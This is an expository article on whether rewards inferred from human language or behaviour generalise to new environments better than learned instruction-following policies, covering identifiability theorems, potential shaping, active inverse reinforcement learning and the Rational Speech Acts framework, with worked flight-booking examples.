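# Generalising learned preferences to unseen environments: inferring rewards from human communication compared with mapping language to actions

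## Rewards, policies and what changes between environments

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from what they say, choose or do. It belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns to act so as to get a high score from a reward function. Engineers usually write this function by hand, but for many jobs nobody knows how, so since the late 1990s researchers have tried to infer it from human behaviour and, later, from human language. The alternative is to train the agent to do what each instruction asks, without a reward function. Agents trained by the two methods can act the same way in every training situation and still act differently in a new one.

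### Basic terms

An environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take in them, and the dynamics, which determine which state follows each action in each state, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state. A reward function scores outcomes or options by how much the person values them. States, actions, dynamics and a reward function together form a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected total discounted reward.

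A robot crossing a house faces a multi-step problem, because each move determines where it stands for the next. Picking one flight from a list of three (the option set) is a one-step problem, because the episode ends after the agent picks.

For one-step choices a very simple reward function often serves. Describe each option x by a few numbers φ(x), its features, give each feature a weight, and add up the products:

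r(x) = θ·φ(x)

Here θ is the list of weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this linear form for tasks such as driving. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used it with eight features in a flight-booking game played with human speakers. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect a choice, so doubling all of them leaves the ranking of the flights unchanged.

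Action mapping learns directly which action an utterance calls for in a given situation, producing an instruction-following policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes the common approach, in which a single network takes the instruction and the agent's observation as input and outputs the action. Developers often train such a network by behaviour cloning, which is supervised copying of demonstrated actions. Reward inference instead uses the utterance as evidence about θ and works out the action afterwards. It is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when the evidence is behaviour rather than words and the method assumes that the behaviour is roughly optimal. Either method transfers if the agent does well, by the person's true reward, in an environment that differs from the training one.

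### The claim of Ng and Russell

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to IRL, quotes the sentence and gives the usual reason for believing it, which is that standard methods can find the right policy given the right reward function.

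A reward function can be much more succinct than a policy. If flights differ only in carrier (three options), price (six levels) and stops (none, one or two), there are 54 distinct flights and 24,804 distinct sets of three. A policy written out as a table needs an entry for every set, while a linear reward function needs a handful of weights. A trained neural network policy can be compact too, because it doesn't store a table, but it has to learn from examples a regularity that the reward weights make explicit.

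Arora and Doshi credit a 1998 paper by Russell with the argument that reward functions transfer better than policies. If the dynamics change slightly, for example because noise is added to the effects of actions, the old policy is probably unusable and there is no straightforward way to revise it, but the reward function stays the same. If new states are added, the reward function needs an extension, while the policy may have to be discarded. Arora and Doshi's own claim is milder. They say the learned reward can be used unchanged if the new agent shares the old one's environment and goals, and remains "a useful basis" if these differ mildly.

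"Definition of the task" also needs qualifying, because Abel, Ho, Littman and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the present step and not on the history. For example, if a traveller never wants the same airline twice in a row, no score for a single flight can capture that preference unless the features include the previous booking.

The slogan is about the person's true reward function. A system that learns from what people say has only an estimate of that function, and many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

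### One user and two sets of flights

Suppose a user gives JetBlue a weight of +1, every $100 of fare a weight of −0.5 and every stop a weight of −0.5.

| Option set | Flight | Carrier + fare + stops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | JetBlue, $300, nonstop | 1 − 1.5 − 0 | −0.5 |
| A | Delta, $200, one stop | 0 − 1.0 − 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A | American, $200, nonstop | 0 − 1.0 − 0 | −1.0 |
| B | JetBlue, $600, one stop | 1 − 3.0 − 0.5 | −2.5 |
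| B | Delta, $200, nonstop | 0 − 1.0 − 0 | −1.0 |
| B | American, $300, nonstop | 0 − 1.5 − 0 | −1.5 |

When the user sees set A and says "the JetBlue flight", any competent instruction follower books it. Later the agent has to choose from set B, and the user is not there to ask. An agent that has learned "choose JetBlue" now books the worst of the three flights. An agent that inferred a reward does no better if it inferred only a liking for JetBlue. With weights of +1 on JetBlue and 0 on price and stops, it scores the JetBlue flight in set B at 1 and the other two at 0, even though the right choice there depends on price and stops.

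The weights are easier to understand in dollars. To this user, JetBlue is worth $200 of fare and avoiding a stop is worth $100. In set A, JetBlue costs $100 more than American, which is a good deal. In set B, it costs $400 more than Delta and adds a stop, so the user would give up $500 of value to gain $200. Assuming that the user prefers lower fares, the request in set A shows that JetBlue is worth more than $100 to them, but it doesn't set an upper limit. A second user for whom JetBlue is worth $600 would have made the same request in set A and would want JetBlue again in set B. To choose correctly for both users in set B, the agent needs further evidence or sensible prior assumptions about what travellers will pay for a favourite airline.

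### Two ways in which action mapping fails

An instruction-following policy can do exactly what the words ask and still be wrong in a new situation, because the words carry no information about that situation. This happens in set B, since the user meant "the JetBlue flight" only for set A. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier instruction-following systems interpret an utterance only in the context that elicited it. Interpreting it better in that context would not help with set B. A new instruction ("the Delta flight") would help, and so would a good estimate of why the user gave the old one. In such cases, inferring rewards means the agent has to ask less often.

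A policy can, however, take a richer input. A network could receive set A, the utterance and set B together, train on thousands of users, and learn to pick Delta without producing an explicit weight. It would still have to solve the same inference problem from the same limited evidence, so both methods face the lack of information in the words, which the plain instruction follower has no way to address.

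The other failure occurs when the instruction is adequate but the learned mapping gets the scene wrong. "Put the butter in the basket" applies to any table with butter and a basket on it, wherever they are, so a robot that reaches for an empty spot has misread the scene. Several recent studies document this failure in vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Most of these studies use variants of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated table-top tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the models OpenVLA and π0 kept reaching for the place where an object had been in training, and their success rate dropped to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) left the objects in place and changed the target in the instruction, but the models still fetched the original object.

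Hou and Zhao (2026) offer a likely reason in *LangGap*. LIBERO assigns only one task to each table layout, so a model can score above 95% by recognising the layout and ignoring the instruction. They built a benchmark with many tasks per layout and added training data to match. On this evidence, more varied data helps but does not yet solve the problem. Success rose from 0% to 90% with training on a single task, but only from 0% to 28% with several tasks at once.

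Instructions can still affect what a policy does. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced the influence of the instruction inside two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, by swapping internal activations between runs. Rephrasing the instruction or mentioning absent objects made comparatively little difference, but leaving it empty or changing its directional words made a large one. Robustness to paraphrase is weak evidence of understanding, since a policy that ignores the instruction will tolerate any wording. It is also weak evidence of other kinds of robustness. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which relies on a separate stage to parse free-form language, lost nothing under paraphrase but 21.3 percentage points under new object layouts.

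A learned reward sometimes avoids the misreading. It has an advantage over a policy when scoring a scene is easier than acting in it. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) give the example of the command "go to the fruit bowl". A valid reward function for this command could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, and the same detector can be used in any house. A policy has to recognise the bowl and also produce a different route in each house, so it can fail at either task. But the detector is also a trained network, and Fu and colleagues report misidentified objects and locations among the common errors of their learned rewards.

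### Kinds of change

Work on generalisation describes a family of related environments with a context, a variable that fixes whatever differs between them. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context sets the starting states, the dynamics and the reward function; *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) also lets it set what the agent observes. This is a very general frame. For comparing rewards with policies, five more specific changes matter:

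- New options. The features and the user's weights stay the same and the combinations on offer are different, as in set B.
- New layouts. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a maze where the way to the goal led round the left of a wall, then moved the wall so that the way led round the right. The goal did not move.
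- New dynamics. The same actions have different effects. Fu, Luo and Levine also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and then shrank and disabled two of its legs. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), gravity or friction varies while the reward function stays fixed by definition.
- New tasks. The instruction itself is new, perhaps a pairing of object and room that never occurred in training. Here the reward function changes along with the words, and what has to carry over is the learned link from words to rewards. Ng and Russell's argument, which is about a fixed task, does not cover this case directly.
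- Shifted correlations between features. If every JetBlue flight in a user's history was nonstop, "likes JetBlue" and "dislikes stops" predict the same bookings until a JetBlue flight with a stop turns up. A feature that coincides in training with what the person values, without being valued itself, is a spurious feature, and it can mislead an inferred reward as easily as a policy.

Robot benchmarks also vary camera position, lighting, background and sensor noise. These changes affect what the agent sees but not what the user cares about, and they are a problem for any network that takes images as input, whether it outputs an action or a score.

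### From a reward to an action

Getting an action from a reward function requires a planner, a procedure that searches for the actions with the highest total reward. With three flights to choose from, the planner only has to compute three scores and take the largest. In a multi-step problem, the planner needs either the dynamics or a chance to learn by trial and error, and it can easily become the weak part of the system.

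In their 2019 house experiments, Fu and colleagues measured how much the results depended on the planner by pairing one learned reward function with different planners in houses that had not appeared in training. An exact solver with full knowledge of each house completed 36.4% of the tasks. DQN, a standard trial-and-error method, completed 8.0%, and 14.9% when it received extra hints computed from the exact solution. Even with a reward network trained directly on the true rewards, the completion rate fell from 65.7% with the exact solver to 9.2% with unaided DQN, because an agent that explores at random almost never reaches the goal and so has nothing to learn from.

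The planner also complicates comparison between the two methods. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* strictly defines zero-shot transfer as performing in the test environments without fine-tuning or adaptation there. A copied policy meets this definition, but a learned reward with a trial-and-error learner does not, because the learner practises in the test environment, while an exact solver is given a complete map of it. Fu and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to learning in the test environment, and they accept that there is a reason to prefer a ready-made policy where such practice would take too long or be unsafe.

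## When a learned reward determines the right action elsewhere: the theorems

If the planner is perfect, whether a learned reward picks the right action in a new environment depends on how far the evidence has narrowed down the reward. An exact condition is known for one-step choices with a linear reward, and the flight example is small enough to check by hand.

### One-step choices

If a user picks flight x when flight y was also on offer, x scores at least as high as y under the user's weights:

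θ·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0

The bracket is the difference vector of the two flights. Each choice adds inequalities of this form, and usually a wide range of weights satisfies them all. But an agent facing a new set of options doesn't have to know θ if the same flight is best under every θ still in that range.

The rewards that fit the observed choices agree on a new choice exactly when its difference vector d lies in the cone spanned by the observed vectors, meaning that d is a sum of non-negative multiples of them. If d = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ and neither c is negative, then θ·d = c₁(θ·d₁) + c₂(θ·d₂), which can't be negative for any θ that fits the observed choices. Conversely, if d lies outside the cone, Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, shows that some θ fits every observed choice and still makes θ·d negative.

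Each flight is a vector (JetBlue, fare in hundreds of dollars, stops), where the first entry is 1 for JetBlue and 0 for other airlines. In set A the user chose JetBlue, (1, 3, 0), over Delta, (0, 2, 1), and American, (0, 2, 0), so the difference vectors are (1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 0). In set B the right choice is Delta, (0, 2, 0), over JetBlue, (1, 6, 1), so the difference vector is (−1, −4, −1). No sum of non-negative multiples of the set A vectors has a negative first entry, so the choice in set A doesn't determine the choice in set B. For example, a user with weights (3, −0.5, −0.5), to whom JetBlue is worth $600, would make the same choice in set A but choose JetBlue in set B.

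General assumptions about travellers enter as extra vectors. "Cheaper is better" adds (0, −1, 0) and "fewer stops are better" adds (0, 0, −1). Set B is still open, because no vector so far counts against JetBlue. One more choice can close it. Suppose the user passes over a nonstop JetBlue flight at $500 for a nonstop American flight at $200, which adds (−1, −3, 0). Then

(−1, −4, −1) = (−1, −3, 0) + (0, −1, 0) + (0, 0, −1)

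and Delta beats JetBlue in set B for every θ that remains. It beats American on fare alone. The agent still can't say what JetBlue is worth to this user, only that it is somewhere between $100 and $300, but it books the right flight.

People are less consistent than this. A common model of a noisy chooser gives option x a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x)/λ), where λ sets the amount of noise. Under this model, the log of the ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y is θ·(φ(x) − φ(y))/λ. An observer who knows λ and sees someone face the same choice many times learns the size of the difference in reward as well as its sign. The inequalities become equations, so the new difference vector only has to be a linear combination of the observed ones, with positive or negative coefficients.

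Even so, endless repetitions of set A would not determine the right choice in set B. They would fix the weight of a stop at −0.5 and the sum of the JetBlue and fare weights at 0.5. But JetBlue costs exactly $100 more than both rivals in set A, so only a different option set can separate a liking for JetBlue from a tolerance for high fares. The theorems about multi-step problems have much the same structure, with dynamics in place of option sets.

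### Potential shaping and the swapped actions

In a multi-step problem a demonstrator may take an action because it is good in itself or because of where it leads, and the action looks the same either way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the resulting ambiguity in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

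r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and this change to the reward is called potential shaping. The potentials cancel along any path because the agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, when the loss is discounted by γ. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best whatever the dynamics. In their 2017 paper on robust rewards, Fu and colleagues restate this result and its converse, that shaping is the only kind of change to a reward that is sure to leave the best policy unchanged when the dynamics are unknown.

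So shaping is harmless as long as the reward depends on the transition that actually happens. But many IRL methods learn a reward r̂(s, a) that leaves out the next state s′. The shaping term then becomes an average of Φ(s′) over the states that action a leads to in training, so it depends on the training dynamics. Under new dynamics, the action leads to different states and the potentials no longer cancel.

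An example with two actions shows the damage. The agent starts in s. In training, "right" leads to y and "left" leads to x, and the episode ends one step later. The true reward is 1 for leaving y and 0 for everything else. We ignore discounting and set Φ(s) = Φ(y) = 1 and Φ(x) = 0.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| s to y | 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| s to x | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
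| y to end | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| x to end | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Under both rewards, going right is worth exactly 1 more than going left. We can use the training dynamics to rewrite the shaped reward in terms of actions, giving 0 for "right", −1 for "left", and nothing for being in y. This rewritten reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly.

If the effects of the actions are then swapped, so that "left" leads to y, the shaped reward on transitions still gives the correct answer, since arriving at y earns a reward of 0 and arriving at x earns −1. The reward on actions, however, sends the agent right, into x.

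This second reward is the old policy rewritten as scores, with 0 for what the demonstrator did and a penalty for anything else. Fu and colleagues show that an IRL method can arrive at such a reward even with no fitting error. When they let their adversarial method score state–action pairs without restriction, the optimum was the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which equals the advantage function (how much worse each action is than the best action in the training environment). Learning a reward function evidently does not guarantee that it will transfer to other environments. A later section reports how agents trained on such rewards behaved.

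### Rewards that depend only on states

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards lead to the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The reward on actions above is disentangled only with respect to the training dynamics. The definition does not allow for the small errors that any method working from a finite number of demonstrations will make. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the optimal policy for the learned reward has a value within ε of the best achievable, measured by the true reward.

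One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state. Such a reward can't favour pressing "right" in itself, so it has to favour y over x. Fu and colleagues state a theorem that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the dynamics meet a "decomposability" condition, the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics. The condition holds if a chain of links joins every pair of states, where two states are linked if both can follow in one step from some common state. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that only a state-only reward can be disentangled for all dynamics.

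The proof of the first theorem works when each action has one certain outcome, but fails when outcomes are random. A two-state environment that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built for another purpose serves as a counterexample. Whatever the agent does, it lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 and in state 1 otherwise. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Both states can follow from either, so the decomposability condition holds. But the actions make no difference, so the demonstrator chooses at random, and the opposite reward (−1 in state 1) explains that behaviour just as well. In any environment where the agent can choose its state, maximising the opposite reward would lead it to choose state 0 instead of state 1.

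The same example counts against a more recent condition. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claim that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if rank(P − I) = |S| − 1. Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Using random matrix theory, they argue that a large random P meets the condition with high probability, and conclude that poor transfer in practice comes from unstable training rather than from the method. In the two-state example both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25), so P − I has rank 1, which meets the condition, but the opposite reward still fits.

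P averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it can hide whether different actions have different effects, which is what matters here. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch test for this by subtracting a reference action's transition matrix from that of each other action, stacking the differences, and requiring the stacked matrix to have rank |S| − 1. In the two-state example, all the differences are zero, so the condition fails, as it should.

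### What one environment identifies

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) asked what an observer could learn about rewards on states and actions from a perfect record of someone's behaviour. Their motivation came partly from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules can't predict the effect of a new policy. To predict it, an economist needs to know what people are trying to get.

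Their demonstrator is the multi-step version of the noisy chooser. It maximises reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices, so it takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. The noise helps the observer because a demonstrator who always took the single best action would show only which action is best, not how much better it is than the others.

Write π(a|s) for the observed probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) for the dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v whatever, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function, the expected total from each state onwards:

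r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over next states s′. With v set to zero, only λ log π remains, which is the old policy rewritten. Any other v adds potential shaping averaged over the training dynamics. Counting unknowns shows the same freedom. In a maze with 49 cells and five actions, a reward on states and actions consists of 245 numbers. The five action probabilities in each cell sum to one, so the policy supplies only 196 independent numbers, leaving 49 free.

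*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general result by treating a data source as a function from reward functions to data. If two rewards produce the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart from that source, even with infinitely many samples, and anything computed from the data has the same ambiguity. A reward computed from one policy in one environment therefore contains no more information about the person's values than the policy does. If the reward transfers better, that is because of added information or assumptions, such as behaviour from a second environment or a restriction on what rewards can depend on.

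### Why a second environment helps

In the two-action example, suppose the observer also sees the demonstrator go left after the swap. A fixed preference for one action can't explain both choices, but a preference for y can.

In general, the formula of Cao and colleagues must give the same reward in both environments. Setting the two versions equal gives |S| × |A| equations, one for each state-action pair, with 2|S| unknowns, the values of each state in the two environments. With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour. If it is the only one, Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing and prove that the reward is identifiable up to that constant.

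Their definition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an equivalent test, which is whether the matrix of the equations' coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1. For 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. A fairly small change in the dynamics can be enough. On a 10 × 10 grid, they identified the reward by replacing the demonstrator's chosen move with a random one with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. They also identified it with fixed dynamics by observing two demonstrators with different discount factors, who weigh immediate rewards against later ones differently. Cao and colleagues show that one environment may suffice if the demonstrator has a known deadline and behaves differently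 as it approaches, while the reward stays the same. This requires that the actions are varied enough and that the observer knows the reward at the end.

Observations from two environments can also fail to determine the true reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this through reward shaping. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same altered reward, the true and altered rewards both fit everything the observer has seen.

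Sometimes no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather or a stock index. A user may love sunshine, but their actions won't reveal this if they can't affect the weather. An agent that also can't affect the weather doesn't need to know about this preference, so the gap in the learned reward does no harm until someone builds an agent that can.

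Rolland and colleagues therefore separate identifying a reward from transferring it. An agent can book the right flight in set B, for example, without knowing what JetBlue is worth. Under their test, a reward learned in two environments transfers to a third if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the reward down any further. Every reward that fits the first two environments then leads to optimal behaviour in the third. Otherwise, at least one reward that fits both leads to suboptimal behaviour there.

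Rolland and colleagues tried the test on two problems with exogenous variables. The first was a grid where random wind pushes the agent about. The reward was never identifiable, but with four demonstrators, each facing a different wind pattern, the learned reward produced the optimal policy under a new pattern, and further demonstrators added nothing. The second was a standard economic model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity. Two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 that identification requires, but the learned reward still transferred to a third environment in which the shocks were at least 15 times as volatile. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of the right three accounting features (sales, capital and investment), they could identify all three weights exactly, removing an ambiguity that extra environments could not.

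### How different the environments have to be

All of these tests are pass-or-fail and assume that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing may not help an observer who has only a finite number of demonstrations. They pair the two-state environment above with another in which the agent lands in state 0 with probability 0.25 whatever it does, except that one action in one state raises this probability by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But the opposite reward still fits the first demonstrator perfectly and the second with an error that shrinks with β, so when β is small, no realistic number of demonstrations would rule that reward out.

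They replace the rank test with the angle between two subspaces. For each environment's dynamics, the reward changes that leave the demonstrator's policy unchanged form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane but usually with more dimensions. The demonstrations in each environment place the true reward near one such subspace. If two of these subspaces cross at a wide angle, any reward near both is also near the true reward. If they are almost parallel, a reward can be near both and still be far from the true one.

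Two subspaces of this kind always share one direction, the constant shift, so the relevant measure is the second principal angle, α, which is the smallest angle between them once that direction is set aside. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics with

ε = ε̂ / (c · sin²(α/2))

where c depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times worse. For a reward learned in a single environment they prove a weaker guarantee: it transfers to nearby dynamics, with an error that grows with the largest angle between the old subspace and the new one.

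These guarantees are very loose. With this kind of noisy demonstrator, a discount factor of 0.9 and four actions, one factor in the bound alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bound covers the worst case and may be improvable. Their gridworld experiment did show an effect in the predicted direction. They learned rewards from two demonstrators, one facing a north wind and one an east wind, and varied the wind's strength. Stronger wind widened the angle, and the learned reward then did better in two new environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but shifted the effects of the actions round, a larger version of the swapped-actions case.

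### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

If different dynamics reveal different parts of the reward, a learner that can choose the dynamics should need fewer demonstrations. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved an early result of this kind in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A learner free to design any environment can determine a reward on d states to within ε by observing behaviour in a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε). Few learners have that freedom. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change the friction or the weight of an object, but it has a limited range of set-ups and needs a skilled person for each demonstration.

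Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this restricted version in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has a fixed list of dynamics. In each of n rounds, it picks one, watches the demonstrator there and updates its estimate of the reward. As with the flights, the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

To choose dynamics well, the learner has to know which combinations of weights are still uncertain and which of them matter. Villin and colleagues measure both by the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the weights. Where the curvature under some dynamics is high, a small change in the weights changes the best policy a lot, so demonstrations there reveal much about those weights, and errors in them do more harm. Where it is zero, as with potential shaping, demonstrations under those dynamics carry no information about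 them. The learner adds up the curvature from every round so far and picks the dynamics under which the best policy depends most on the weights it knows least about. Computing the curvature requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner starts by going through the list of dynamics in turn.

After the warm-up, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many demonstrations. The number of dynamics on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. In the earlier algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, halving the demonstrators' error under the learned reward takes about four times as many demonstrations. For dynamics not on the list, the bound has a second term, which covers directions of the reward that no listed dynamics reveal. Reducing this term requires a better list, since more demonstrations don't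 shrink it.

The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the right features, that the demonstrator is optimal apart from random noise, and that the learner knows how much noise there is. Villin and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in an appendix, but this adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall.

The experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had a list of ten dynamics and 100 demonstrations, and was then tested on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst loss (lower is better) over those 1,000, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In a "uniform" list, all the dynamics differ from one another to a similar degree. In a "mixed" list, some are near-duplicates and others are isolated.

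| Method | Demonstrations come from | Uniform list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice without warm-up | chosen dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active choice after warm-up | chosen dynamics | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, all dynamics in turn | all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The last two rows bear most directly on the choice between rewards and policies. With demonstrations from one environment, the copied policy did better than the inferred reward on unseen dynamics for both kinds of list. This is probably because a planner acts on every part of the reward, including the parts the demonstrations left undetermined, while a copied policy keeps behaving as it did before. With demonstrations from several environments, the inferred reward did much better than the copied policy on the uniform list. On the mixed list,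 a reward inferred from all ten environments in turn barely beat a policy copied from one, and the inferred reward did clearly better only when the demonstrations were well chosen.

The test was hard for single-environment IRL, though. Each state-action pair had its own feature, so the learner had to estimate 100 separate weights and had no structure to use. With three good features, as in the investment model, the result might well be different.

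The largest saving came in a second experiment, which used 100 small mazes and three goals of different value. Active choice without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. The paper's summary reports this result as "up to five times fewer" demonstrations, but the theorem does not cover this variant. The version with the warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

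The learner often asked for demonstrations in mazes with no reachable goal. A demonstrator who fits the model wanders evenly through such a maze, which shows the learner that all the ordinary cells are worth the same. But a person might give up or look for a way through the wall, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion.

### What the theorems assume away

All the multi-step results assume that the states and actions are the same in every environment and only the transitions between states change, so the theorems don't cover a new room or a new airline. They also assume that the learner knows or can estimate the training dynamics, and that it can compute the best policy in the new environment. The house experiments in the previous section showed that this last assumption is far from guaranteed.

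These theorems assume that the demonstrator errs only at random. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the idealised model, and they extend their results to a wider family of noise models, but all of these still make better actions more likely than worse ones. They don't cover a person who regularly misjudges something. The theorems also require the reward function to be the same in every environment. Comparing environments depends on this, because the learner attributes any difference in behaviour between them to the dynamics. If the person wants different things in two environments, the learner fits a single reward that matches neither set of preferences. A later section covers the evidence on both assumptions.

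Most of the guarantees are also worst-case statements, giving conditions under which every reward that fits the evidence will transfer. When the condition fails, at least one of these rewards will not transfer, but a learner with sensible prior assumptions may never choose it.

Nearly all of these theorems use behaviour as evidence. Skalse and colleagues built their framework to compare behaviour with other sources, each of which leaves its own set of rewards indistinguishable. That set only has to be small enough for the task. The cone condition is one case of this requirement, where a user's past choices leave many weights possible and the task is to pick a flight from set B.

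In the swapped-actions example, "go left and arrive at y" never happens in training, so demonstrations there don't constrain its reward. Ranking only the paths that occur in training leaves the same gap. But people can also rank paths they imagine, and preferring "left, then y" to "right, then x" rules out the reward on actions. Saying "I want to get to y" also rules it out, if the listener takes the words as a statement about y and not as another way of saying "go right".

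## What an utterance reveals about a reward beyond the action it requests

To learn more from "I want to get to y" than from "go right", a listener needs a model of how people choose their words.

### The Rational Speech Acts framework

Most such models build on the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In RSA, a listener reasons about a speaker, who has reasoned about a simpler listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains this with Frank and Goodman's example, in which a speaker must use a single word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square.

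The recursion starts from a literal listener, L₀, who takes words at face value:

L₀(s|u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is the object, u is the word, P(s) is the listener's prior belief, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if not. L₀ gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each when the word is "blue", and gives the blue circle a probability of 1 when the word is "circle".

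The speaker, S₁, prefers words that lead L₀ to the right object:

S₁(u|s) ∝ exp(β · (log L₀(s|u) − C(u)))

C(u) is the penalty for saying u, such as its length, and β sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word. With β = 1 and no penalties, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3, because "circle" is twice as likely to make the listener pick the blue circle. No single word identifies the blue square, so a speaker who means it says "blue" or "square" with equal probability.

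The pragmatic listener, L₁, works backwards from the speaker:

L₁(s|u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u|s)

For "blue", the values are 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle, which normalise to probabilities of 60% and 40%. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available. A strong prior can reverse this conclusion. If L₁ assigns the circle a prior probability of 70%, the circle remains more likely after "blue", at 61%.

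The recursion could continue, but according to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), studies of human communication mostly stop here or at one further speaker who anticipates L₁.

The standard pragmatic listener starts from an utterance's literal meaning, and *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that it gives zero probability to any interpretation that the literal meaning rules out. If a traveller says "I just love 6 a.m. departures" sarcastically, this listener would infer that they like early departures. The paper proposes a listener that also reasons about whether the speaker is being ironic or exaggerating.

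As *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out, classical RSA interprets a single utterance in a world that doesn't change. This also limits its use for learning preferences, because a preference has to carry over to later choices.

### Utterances beside other evidence about reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put reward functions in the place of objects. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice c from some choice set C, made by the same noisy chooser as in the previous section:

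P(c|r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

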